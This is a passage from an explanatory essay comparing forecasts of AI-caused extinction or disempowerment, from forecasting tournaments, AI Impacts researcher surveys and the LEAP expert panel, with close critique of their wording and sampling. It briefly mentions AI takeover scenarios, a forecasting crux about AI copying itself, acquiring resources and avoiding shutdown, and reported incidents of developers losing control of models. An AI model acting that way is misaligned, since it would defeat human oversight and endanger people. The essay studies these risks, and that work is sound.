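The two groups also agreed more about when advanced AI would arrive than about its effects. The median expert expected it, as the organisers defined it, in 2046, and the median superforecaster in 2060. But AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2–3%. Karger thinks this difference explains much of the disagreement about risk. Superforecasters expected capable AI that people would regulate and adopt gradually, while the experts thought a sudden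 transformation much more likely.

Participants who expected low risk also argued that killing everyone would be very hard, since millions of people live in remote places that an AI would have little reason to reach. Those who expected high risk replied that AI might use engineered diseases or nuclear weapons, and that an attack might need to succeed only once.

Superforecasters gave AI priority despite their low figures for it. When the organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, between different threats, both groups gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters did so even though they put the probability of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4%, almost twice their figure for AI.

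After the tournament, the organisers asked what would happen if artificial general intelligence arrived by 2070. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose to 1%, from 0.225% among those who answered the follow-up survey, and the AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. She takes this as a sign of how much the forecasts depend on when such AI arrives, but much of the apparent rise may come from counting other causes of extinction. The follow-up question didn't require AI to be the cause, and the tournament medians for extinction from any cause were already 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts of all kinds.

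Months of argument changed participants' forecasts only a little. In their first, private forecasts of human extinction from AI by 2100, the median superforecaster gave 0.5% and the median AI expert 6%. The final figures were 0.38% and 3%, which halved the gap in percentage points, but the experts' figure was still roughly ten times the superforecasters'. Karger put little weight even on this narrowing, because participants had influenced one another and AI safety had been in the news. He followed the discussions live and found some excellent and others like a quarrel between ten-year-olds.

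### The adversarial collaboration

Some readers of the results suspected that the superforecasters had never properly engaged with the case for AI risk. To find out, the institute brought a smaller group together in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The other 11 participants were people the researchers expected to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. Their names came from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, and from a wider search for AI safety and generalist researchers.

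The researchers chose people because they disagreed, so the forecasts of 20% and 0.12% don't show how common either view is. The definition of existential catastrophe was also unusually narrow. It covered only extinction, or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stayed below one million or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year. A future in which billions of people live under the control of machines would not count. One worried participant lowered a forecast after deciding that some of the danger came from this kind of AI takeover, which the definition excluded.

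Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. The sceptics read background material on AI risk, and most attended question sessions with specialists from organisations including DeepMind. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other side, and each had to summarise the other's views.

The sceptics' median forecast moved from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's from 25% to 20%. Six of the 11 worried participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs, but three of the six attributed the change to how governments and the public responded to AI after GPT-4's release. Some sceptics raised their forecasts and others lowered them, and the group's mean fell slightly while its median rose. The two groups' final forecasts did not overlap, as the highest among the sceptics was 2% and the lowest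 in the worried group was 2.4%.

Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap. When the researchers asked for the best arguments on each side, the two groups produced similar lists. Both included the sceptics' argument that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out. One worried participant argued that many things would also have to go right for humanity to survive, but the sceptics' summary of the other side omitted this point.

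Different expectations about the next few years explained little either. The participants and researchers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, short-term questions whose answers might change people's minds. One of the strongest was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar body would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the sceptics gave this roughly a 1% chance, and that such a finding would raise their forecast of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%.

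Forecasters with very low probabilities could not have expected any crux, however good the question, to change their forecasts much. A person's present probability must equal the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Someone at 0.1% can therefore expect at most a 10% chance of moving to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%.

The two groups disagreed mainly about the longer term. Both thought AI would probably outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant thinking tasks by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the worried group. But the worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. This helps explain why the two groups' forecasts for a broader set of bad outcomes over a thousand years were so close.

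The sceptics also doubted that AI could kill everyone, but this explains only part of the gap. On whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the sceptics' median was still 1%, compared with 32% for the other group.

Rosenberg and colleagues traced the rest of the disagreement to broader beliefs. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried participants started from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. The worried participants were also more willing to trust arguments with several theoretical steps. For both groups, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their minds. This may be sensible, since a trusted colleague's change of mind suggests new evidence, but it also means the 11 forecasts on each side were not independent.

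### Samotsvety's higher estimate

Some good forecasters give fairly high figures. In 2022, Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with strong records on public forecasting platforms, put the chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, assuming no other catastrophe came before advanced AI. A few of its members were also superforecasters.

Eleven Samotsvety members gave forecasts ranging from 3% to 91.5%. The group dropped the highest and lowest and took the geometric mean of the odds. For three invented forecasts of 5%, 20% and 60%, the odds are 0.053, 0.25 and 1.5. Their geometric mean is 0.27, a probability of 21%, while the median forecast is 20% and the ordinary mean is 28%. The method's result is closer to the median than to the mean in this case, so the method is unlikely to be the main reason for Samotsvety's high result.

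The difference in what was forecast explains more of the gap. A takeover is a form of permanent disempowerment, which the tournament's AI catastrophe questions did not cover. The figures would still be hard to reconcile, because if 25% for takeover and 2.13% for catastrophe were both right, fewer than one takeover in ten could kill more than a tenth of humanity.

Samotsvety's members may have known more about AI. About five had some expertise in it, and most had at least read a long report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith on AI systems that seek power. The group had also recruited partly through friends, which tilted it towards effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good and whose members often treat AI as a leading threat. The five forecasters who had not been deeply involved in the movement before joining gave a combined 14%, much lower than the full group's estimate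 but still far above that of the tournament's superforecasters. Five people are too few to conclude much more from.

### Objections to the tournament figures

A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, against 19% of the superforecasters. Karger agreed that this was a serious problem for measuring persuasion, because nobody knows how the missing experts would have responded to months of argument. He was less worried about the final medians, since he thought the missing experts would not have changed their forecasts much. But if they were more worried than the experts who stayed, the final median of 3% is too low, even if their forecasts would not have changed.

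Selection affected the samples before anyone dropped out. The same reader suggested that experts willing to spend months debating the end of the world were probably unusually open to unorthodox ideas, which would push their estimates up. Karger suspected that some of the most worried experts were too busy working on the risks to take part, which would push the estimates down. He also recalled three superforecasters who declined because they thought the experts were plainly wrong and would rather do crosswords. The superforecasters who took part may therefore have been more worried than superforecasters in general. Neither sample was drawn from a defined population, so nobody can calculate which bias is largest.

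About 42% of the experts said they had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Ties to the movement probably raised the experts' estimates, but it is unclear by how much, because people who already fear AI are more likely to join. The critics' strongest point is that experts with these ties read the same authors and discuss the same arguments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

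The organisers may have added to this effect. Their background material for the AI question listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5%. Experts who felt unsure may have stayed close to that number, which could help explain why the experts' first median was 6%. But superforecasters had the same list and started at 0.5%, so it didn't force anyone towards 5%. They may have been better at resisting its influence, though, or less inclined to trust the people on it. Anchoring could also have held down the most worried participants' estimates, if they were reluctant to go far above the published figures.

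The opposite complaint is that most superforecasters knew too little about AI. Many suspected that recent progress was hype, and one participant, whom Rosenberg and colleagues quote, admitted that he had not been ready to explain why it wasn't. The adversarial collaboration is the best available test of this objection. About 80 hours of reading and discussion barely changed the median sceptic's estimate, so simple ignorance of the arguments is an unlikely explanation for the sceptics' low estimates. The result is weaker evidence about superforecasters in general, because the researchers had picked sceptics whose estimates were already below 1%. A few weeks of reading also cannot replace years of building AI systems, if a good forecast requires that kind of experience.

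### The answer-scale experiment

Alongside the tournament, the institute surveyed members of the public, mostly college graduates from the United States and Britain. Their median forecast of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 2%, between the superforecasters' and the experts' figures.

Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that his team then returned to the same people with a list of eight or ten events whose low probabilities are known, such as death by lightning. The median estimate for extinction caused by AI fell from 2% to one in 30 million, and the median for extinction from any cause fell from 5% to one in 15 million. Karger attributed the drop to the list of comparisons, while readers commenting on the institute's announcement attributed it to answering in odds instead of percentages. Both seem to have changed at once, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

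Lower answers are not necessarily more accurate. The tournament's experts and superforecasters agreed that natural causes alone have about a 0.004% chance of ending humanity by 2100, or roughly one in 25,000. An estimate of one in 15 million for all causes together is about 600 times smaller, which cannot be right if the estimate for natural causes is even close. A follow-up helps explain such low answers. When Karger's team removed the least likely events from the list, several people chose the smallest number left. They seem to have used the lowest point on the scale to mean "extremely unlikely".

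Karger had not repeated the test with experts or superforecasters. One of the institute's employees, replying to readers in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on them, because most experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to thinking in probabilities. This is plausible, but the effect on the public was so large that even a tiny fraction of it would matter. If a new scale lowered the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 only tenfold, it would fall from 0.38% to 0.038%.

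Interviewers who ask for a P(doom) also set the scale for the answer, usually a percentage with no comparisons. Karger gave the example of Lina Khan, who, as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said on a podcast that she was an optimist about AI and then, by his recollection, put the chance that it would cause human extinction at about 15%. A company leader who says 10% on stage may likewise be choosing a number that sounds small, without comparing it with other things that have a one in ten chance of happening.

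## Surveys of AI researchers

The 2022 tournament's figures for AI experts come from about 30 people who volunteered for months of debate. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, surveys large numbers of AI researchers for about 15 minutes each. Katja Grace has led all four rounds of its Expert Survey on Progress in AI, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. AI Impacts has not published the 2024 results, which Grace described as "coming soon" in its *FAQ* of October 2025. The newest published answers date from October 2023, more than three years ago.

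### Who took part

AI Impacts surveys people who have recently published at leading AI venues, rather than choosing experts by reputation. In 2022 it invited a random half of NeurIPS and ICML authors, and 738 people (17%) responded. In 2023 it invited authors from five conferences and a journal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports that 18,459 of the 20,066 email addresses collected worked, and that 2,778 people (15%) responded.

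The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", to keep people's views on risk from affecting whether they took part. The team first offered $50 to one small group and nothing to another. The group offered money responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone and then sent several reminders. The survey took a median of 16 minutes.

To keep the survey short, Grace and colleagues gave each participant a random selection of the questions. They also wrote several versions of some questions and assigned them at random. Since the groups that saw different versions differed only by chance, a clear difference between their answers must come from the wording. The extinction question had three versions, and 95% of participants answered one of them. Some readers wrongly took the small number of answers to a given version as a sign that people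 had skipped the question.

### The questions about extinction

Almost all participants answered two questions that mentioned extinction. For the first, more general question, they had to assume that machines would at some point be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, without help ("high-level machine intelligence"). They then estimated the long-run impact on humanity by dividing 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

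Near the end of the survey, each participant received one of three versions of a more direct question. All three began "What probability do you put on" and included the phrase "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The table shows the words that differed and the medians and means from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

| Question | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
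|---|---|---|---|---|
| General question: "extremely bad" outcome | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| "future AI advances causing" extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing" extinction or disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| "future AI advances causing" extinction or disempowerment "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

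The 14.4% mean comes only from the version of the question with a 100-year limit. Quoting it as the average researcher's P(doom) leaves out that half of the people who saw that version answered 5% or less.

Grace and colleagues describe the last column in one place as the share who gave "greater than" 10% and elsewhere as the share who gave at least 10%. The second must be right, because the median answer to the version about control was 10%, and it would have been higher if 51% of the people who saw that version had answered above 10%.

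### What the wording changed

Losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI advances could end in extinction or disempowerment, so the version about control should never get a higher probability than the version about AI advances in general. Yet the median for the control version was twice as high. With groups of this size, a gap of four percentage points in the last column would arise by chance about one time in ten. But AI Impacts got the same medians from the same two versions in 2022, so chance is a less likely explanation. Naming a mechanism probably makes a disaster easier to imagine. Some participants may also have misread the question as asking what would happen if people did lose control.

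The doubling of the median exaggerates this effect, because people tend to estimate probabilities in round numbers. Among those who saw the general wording about AI advances, 47% gave at least 10%, so the median dropped to the next popular answer, 5%. Among those who saw the wording about control, 51% gave at least 10%, so the median was 10%. The means, 16.2% and 19.4%, give a better idea of how much the wording mattered.

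Adding a 100-year limit to the question lowered the mean from 16.2% to 14.4% and left the median at 5%. Taken literally, the two means put almost nine-tenths of future risk from AI within the next century. Researchers may well believe that, since they gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of being feasible by 2047. Or they may have reported their general level of worry and paid little attention to the time limit. The survey can't separate these explanations because no participant saw both versions of the question.

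The general question produced the lowest mean, 9%, although it arguably should have produced the highest. It assumed that high-level machine intelligence would exist, and its "extremely bad" category seems at least as broad as extinction or severe disempowerment. The same people answered both questions, so the difference can't come from who took part. Participants answering the general question had to divide 100% among five outcomes, and may have put some grim futures under "on balance bad" (median 15%), an option the direct question didn't have.

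Wording had an even larger effect on forecasts of timing. Half the participants named the years by which high-level machine intelligence would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, and the other half gave its probability after fixed numbers of years. The first method put the 50% chance 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away. When Grace and colleagues asked about the automation of all occupations instead of all tasks, the date for a 50% chance moved from 2047 to 2116, although the two events are nearly the same. They conclude that even the combined answers to a question may not be accurate.

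The median probability given to an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The mean fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, and the share of participants who gave at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. The fall is surprising because ChatGPT came out between those two rounds and participants brought forward their forecast for high-level machine intelligence by 13 years. Some of the fall may reflect differences in who finished the survey, since 95% of participants did so in 2023 but only 73% in 2022. The addition of new publication venues doesn't explain the fall, because researchers from those venues gave similar answers to researchers from the original two.

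The median is also stable partly because respondents tend to choose round numbers. In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked researchers who had published at the same two conferences about the same five outcomes, and their median probability for the extremely bad outcome was 2%. Researchers had no obvious reason to become less worried after 2016 and then more worried by 2022. A difference between 2% and 5% is probably too small to interpret in surveys of this kind.

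### Criticisms and replies

About 85% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 did not respond, and how they would have answered is unknown. At least one, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined because of the questions themselves. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected that many of them came from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and that asking about extinction in this way itself promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence.

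AI Impacts replies that few people can have acted as Dietterich did. Only about 15% of those who opened the survey left without answering anything, and they would not have seen the word "extinction" until the third page. Half of the participants also rated everyday dangers such as misinformation and inequality before the survey mentioned extinction, even as an example. In 2024 the organisers added a link where people could explain why they were declining. Of the 12 who used it, two wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, and Grace thinks the implied figure of roughly 10% of nonrespondents is probably too high.

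The published figures allow a rough test of nonresponse bias. On the general question, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Suppose a tenth of nonrespondents didn't take part because they thought the risk negligible, and the rest resembled the respondents. About 53% of everyone invited would then still give at least 5%, so the median would not change. It would fall below 5% only if fewer than about 49% of all nonrespondents would have given at least 5%. AI Impacts calls it implausible that "massive bias" produced its result, but a gap of nine or ten points between respondents and nonrespondents would be enough to lower the median. The finding that a large minority of researchers take the risk seriously is much more secure, since it would hold even if the gap were far bigger.

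Grace and colleagues also compared public information on samples of respondents and non-respondents. Women, industry researchers and highly cited authors were less likely to respond. Women tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but made up only about a tenth of the population. People in Asia were also less likely to respond, and those who took their first degree there gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment than others, so correcting for the lower response rate in Asia would raise the estimate. These comparisons can't show whether worried researchers were more willing to respond than others with the same job, country and number of citations.

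Critics also point to the survey's funding, which came from Open Philanthropy, the foundation behind the adversarial collaboration, and from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Grace answers that money for this work is easy to find, so she has little need to please anyone. Much of the money went to participants, and she thinks it would be strange to spend about $100,000 on reducing bias and then reintroduce it for the funders' sake. This is a good answer to the suspicion of tampering but a weaker one to Dietterich's complaint about the choice of questions. A team can sample carefully and still ask about extinction because it shares its funders' view that the subject is important.

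Another objection is that participants gave the matter little thought. The survey took 16 minutes and included many other questions, so few could have spent more than a minute or two on extinction. Only 10.3% said they had previously thought "a great deal" about the social effects of machines smarter than people.

Grace concedes that the answers are rough guesses but gives two reasons for collecting them. The survey disproved the frequent claim that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk. Governments also have to act on some guess about the future, and she would rather they used the guesses of thousands of informed people than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge. Both arguments are sound, but neither is a reason to treat 5% as more accurate than 1% or 15%.

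She also cites as evidence against bias the people who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of advanced AI. Their median was 5%, the same as the whole group's, so committed campaigners can't be responsible for that figure. People who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" gave a median of 9%. Either thinking about the problem makes people more worried, or worried people think about it more, and Grace and colleagues say they can't tell which. The same paper reports a much wider gap on the general question, where 71% of those who had thought more gave an extremely bad outcome a probability above 10%, compared with 34% of those who had thought less. Those shares are incompatible with the 5% median it reports for each group, so at least one set of figures must be wrong.

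The survey could also have captured a habit of answering with small whole numbers. The answer-scale experiment, in which the public's estimates fell almost a millionfold, suggests such a habit. AI Impacts points out that a researcher who believed the chance was one in a million, and felt obliged to enter a whole number, would choose 0% or 1% rather than 5%. Many participants also gave 10% or more, which is hard to explain as a clumsy version of a tiny number, so a millionfold error is unlikely. An error of two or three times would be harder to detect, because every participant answered in percentages without any comparison.

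AI Impacts largely accepts the criticism of the "extinction" label. Its direct questions combined extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", because its researchers cared about any event that would in effect end humanity's story, so the answers don't show how much of the probability belongs to literal extinction. Grace suspects that the share is low, since some participants wrote about other dangers in their comments, and AI researchers often tell her that they worry more about outcomes short of extinction. A headline that reports the survey's 5% as "a 5% chance that AI kills everyone" is therefore wrong, perhaps by a lot. The 5% also isn't directly comparable with the 3% that the tournament's AI experts gave for extinction alone.

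### The same outcome, different people

The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the Summit on Existential Security, a small gathering for leaders of work on existential risk. In February 2026, the organisers asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The 59 people who allowed the organisers to publish their answers gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. Half of the answers lay between 14% and 50%, and nine people gave 70% or more. The lowest answer was 5%, which was also the median answer AI authors gave to most versions of AI Impacts' question.

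The table compares the summit with groups from AI Impacts' 2023 survey. The outcome is extinction or lasting disempowerment in every row.

| Group | Median |
|---|---|
| AI authors who had thought little about the social effects of advanced AI | 5% |
| AI authors with a first degree from North America or Europe | 5% |
| AI authors in universities, and those in industry | 5% each |
| AI authors who had thought a lot about those effects | 9% |
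| AI authors with a first degree from Asia | 10% |
| Attendees of the 2026 summit | 25% |

The questions differed in scope and time frame. The summit's question did not mention AI, so attendees could include nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, which would tend to raise their estimates. It also ended in 2100, while AI Impacts' version with a time limit ran to about 2123, and the shorter period would tend to lower them. Neither difference looks large enough to explain a fivefold gap.

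The dates of the surveys might matter more, since AI improved a lot between October 2023 and February 2026. But AI Impacts' median for an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5% from 2016 to 2023, when AI was also improving quickly, so progress alone doesn't reliably raise researchers' estimates. The attendees expected advanced AI earlier, with a median date of 2033 for an even chance of AI that could automate more than 90% of jobs, but this doesn't explain much either. The correlation between attendees' dates and their probabilities of catastrophe was only −0.25, so differences in timing accounted for about 6% of the variation in their risk estimates.

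That leaves the choice of people as the main explanation. The organisers invited leaders of efforts to prevent existential catastrophe, and few people devote their careers to a danger they consider remote. One critic complained that the organisers had also favoured guests who shared a particular set of ideas, and had circulated influential memos on the same topics before the survey. The organisers accepted that the group was selected for its beliefs but thought the memos had less influence, because many attendees probably answered before reading them. Some attendees were less gloomy about extinction than the headline figure suggests. One put the probability of extinction below 10% and thought most of the danger was permanent disempowerment, which they said might still leave a future worth having.

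Selection of this kind matters much less in a large survey. If all 59 attendees had joined the 655 people who answered AI Impacts' version with a time limit, the mean would have risen from 14.4% to 16.0% and the median would hardly have moved. This supports AI Impacts' claim that a few dozen committed safety researchers could not have produced its results. The phrase "experts say" conveys little about a P(doom) figure, because both groups consist of experts and a journalist could truthfully report that experts put the risk at 5% or at 25%.

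### Surveys that did not ask for a probability

Several recent surveys of specialists have measured concern about AI in other ways. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team concludes that existential danger is not the researchers' main worry. It argues that researchers' opinions are useful for understanding current perceptions of risk, not for making predictions.

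This result is compatible with AI Impacts' figures. In the 2023 survey, 86% of participants thought AI-generated misinformation deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than for any other listed danger. A researcher can worry most about misinformation, which is already happening, and still give extinction or disempowerment a 5% chance, but naming only one worry would not reveal that estimate. The London survey is also more vulnerable to nonresponse bias. AI Impacts puts that survey's response rate at 4%, compared with 15% for its own.

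*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In a 2023 AI Impacts survey, 35% of respondents said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% said faster progress would. Opinion may have shifted towards caution, but the two questions differ too much to measure the change. Support for a slowdown also doesn't imply a particular probability of catastrophe, because people want more time for other reasons too, such as concern about unemployment or misinformation.

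The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, surveyed national security specialists between 30 April and 15 July 2026. According to IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 61% judged the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI to be at least as high as the maximum they would accept while the United States kept pushing for leadership in AI. Unlike a bare P(doom), this result relates the risk to a decision, but it doesn't show what probabilities the respondents had in mind. A respondent who estimates 2% and would tolerate 1% counts the same as one who estimates 40% and would tolerate 20%. The lead author, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, said that the recent security incidents in which developers lost control of advanced models all happened after the survey closed, and that she was sure they would have influenced the results.

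## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

A single survey can become outdated as AI changes, so the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, has surveyed the same people about once a month since June 2025. It calls the project the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) and each round a wave. Wave 9, in May and June 2026, asked about AI catastrophes.

### Who is on the panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) includes 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three waves: 119 policy specialists, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. The researchers wanted people whom policymakers would likely consult, so they built lists of highly cited AI researchers, leading economists, contributors to the largest AI models and research staff at think tanks. They also invited people TIME magazine had named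 as the most influential in AI, and asked invitees to recommend others. The panel isn't fully independent of the companies whose leaders appear earlier, since 20 members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

The four main lists held about 4,000 names, and 280 of those people (7%) took part. That is roughly half the response rate of AI Impacts' 2023 survey, although a monthly commitment is far more demanding than one 16-minute questionnaire. About 28% of the experts who responded had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of those invited, while staff of top AI labs made up 8% of respondents and 18% of invitees. Murphy and colleagues corrected for this by giving more weight to under-represented groups, and the overall results barely changed. But they made that check on questions about AI progress and its uses, and ties to effective altruism probably matter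 more on questions about catastrophe.

The panel also has 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The institute weighted the public group's answers to match the US population, but it recruited most of the group from people who had worked hard in its earlier studies, so they are probably more careful than the average American.

Experts earn about $167 per wave and superforecasters $83. Each wave has five or six questions. The median expert spent 44 minutes per wave, or roughly eight minutes per question, and the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes. Participants explain each forecast in writing and can win prizes for the best explanations. The explanations totaled 1.7 million words over the first three waves. The institute also pays for accuracy once it can score a question.

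### Slow, moderate and rapid progress

Many of the panel's forecasts depend on three descriptions of what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030, whether or not people use it that way. AI counts as able to do a task only if it costs no more than a human professional did in 2025 and is about as reliable. The table condenses the descriptions, which Murphy and colleagues set out over several pages.

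| Area | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Good literature reviews, but people make nearly all breakthroughs | Automated labs help human teams make quick, incremental advances | AI finishes years of research in days, weeks or months and invents revolutionary technologies |
| Freelance software jobs | About half of those that take an expert eight hours | Almost all that take an expert up to five days | Better than any human freelancer |
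| Fiction | Respectable short stories | Novels that a publisher would accept with normal editing | Novels fit for a Pulitzer or Booker Prize |
| Driving | Still limited in where or when it works | Anywhere a human can drive | Off-road as well, and far safer than people |
| Housework | Robots load a dishwasher in some modern homes, slowly and with some help | As fast as most people in any US home | Faster than most people in any home, plumbing repairs included |

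As of December 2026, AI progress doesn't match any single scenario. In mathematics, AI has already gone beyond the slow scenario. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), OpenAI published a solution in September to the Navier–Stokes problem, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours. Murphy and colleagues had listed the problem as one of six famous unsolved problems when they surveyed the panel in 2025.

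Software probably lies between the slow and moderate scenarios. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that public models can complete tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours, with a 50% success rate. That is well over eight hours and less than five working days, but a 50% success rate falls short of professional reliability.

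AI seems further behind on housework. A December 2025 comment on titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* noted that the forecasting site Metaculus put a reliable household robot in mid-2032, later than in even the slow scenario. Anyone choosing a column must decide how much such gaps matter, though for catastrophic risk, skill at research and hacking is presumably more important than skill at housework.

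### A forecast of votes reported as a probability

In Wave 1 the institute asked experts what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match for progress by then. On average, experts expected 23% to choose "rapid" and 28% "slow". The first version of the panel paper presented the 23% as the chance of rapid progress, and used it to show that experts expected slower progress than company leaders did.

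Yarrow Bouchard, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that panellists had forecast a share of votes. The pseudonymous blogger titotal then worked out why the difference matters. Call *p* the probability a panellist gives to rapid progress, *a* the share of the panel she expects to vote "rapid" if it happens, and *b* the share she expects to vote "rapid" if it doesn't. Her best forecast of the vote is then:

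expected share = p × a + (1 − p) × b

Suppose a forecaster expects 23% of the panel to say that progress was rapid. If she thinks 90% of the panel would recognise rapid progress and 10% would see it where there was none, her probability of rapid progress, *p*, is about 16%. If she expects 80% and 20%, *p* is 5%, and if she expects 70% and 5%, it is about 28%. She would give the same answer, 23%, in all three cases.

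Panellists may not have reasoned this way. titotal thinks many of them probably misread the question, which came with more than three pages of text, and one superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading it. It is therefore unclear which question panellists were answering when they produced the 23% figure.

The institute corrected the paper and its online summary, which now give the figure as the share of panellists whom the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario. Ezra Karger, who leads much of the institute's research, defended the question because people may disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, but the institute can count votes and reward accurate forecasts of them. He also argued that the mistake does not affect the paper's five main findings much, since each rests on several pieces of evidence. titotal accepted that the rest of the paper stands, but recommended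 also asking panellists directly for their own probability. This would add one question and remove the ambiguity.

Bouchard also complained that the slow scenario already assumes a lot of progress and that panellists had no option for less. Those who doubted that robots would be loading dishwashers by 2030 still had to choose one of the three scenarios, and the wording may have led others to treat large advances as a minimum. One of the researchers replied that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already come true. Progress in 2026 has weakened the complaint for research and software, but not for robots.

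### Rising expectations

In Wave 8, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the institute repeated one of its first questions to compare the same people's answers nine months apart. It asked them how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, on a scale devised by the writer Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 one of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans.

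Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the average expected level among people who answered both times. Experts rose from 7.86 to 8.06, superforecasters from 7.50 to 7.89, and the public from 7.18 to 7.25. The gap between experts and superforecasters roughly halved because superforecasters moved further. About 74% of respondents stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one.

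A higher level on Silver's scale doesn't imply a higher risk. Human extinction would be a level 10 event, but an end to disease and poverty might be one too. In the same wave, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 42% of the public.

Wave 8 also provides a check on the 23% given to the rapid scenario. The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms highly skilled professionals on nearly all non-physical work at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed and, if they did, a one-in-four chance that they would agree by 2039. Multiplying the two gives about a 20% chance by 2039. The rapid scenario is stricter, since it includes physical work and is set in 2030. Experts whose answers were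 consistent could hardly give the full rapid scenario a 23% chance, although they might choose it as the "best match" for a world that fell somewhat short of it.

### Forecasts of catastrophe

In Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, panelists estimated the probability of a catastrophe (10% threshold) caused directly by AI, first with no assumption about progress and then under particular scenarios. The figures with no assumption about progress come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). All figures are expert medians.

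| Progress by 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Assuming rapid progress multiplies the estimated risk by five for 2050 and 2100, and by more than twelve for 2030. Even under that assumption, the median expert puts the risk at only 1% by the end of 2030, rising to 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. The risk therefore grows by about 0.2 percentage points a year between 2030 and 2050, and by about half that afterwards.

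The middle row is closer to the slow row than to the rapid one. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, a 2% risk by 2050 would imply a 25% chance of rapid progress, because 0.25 × 5% + 0.75 × 1% = 2%. The same calculation for 2100 gives 37.5%. These figures are rough, since moderate progress is also possible and a group's median forecasts need not be consistent with each other, as one person's beliefs should be. For a reader who thinks progress is already rapid, the bottom row is the relevant one.

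Optimists and pessimists agreed in their written explanations that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, they disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective rules before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity. Pichai's optimism is based on a similar hope that people will rally as the danger grows.

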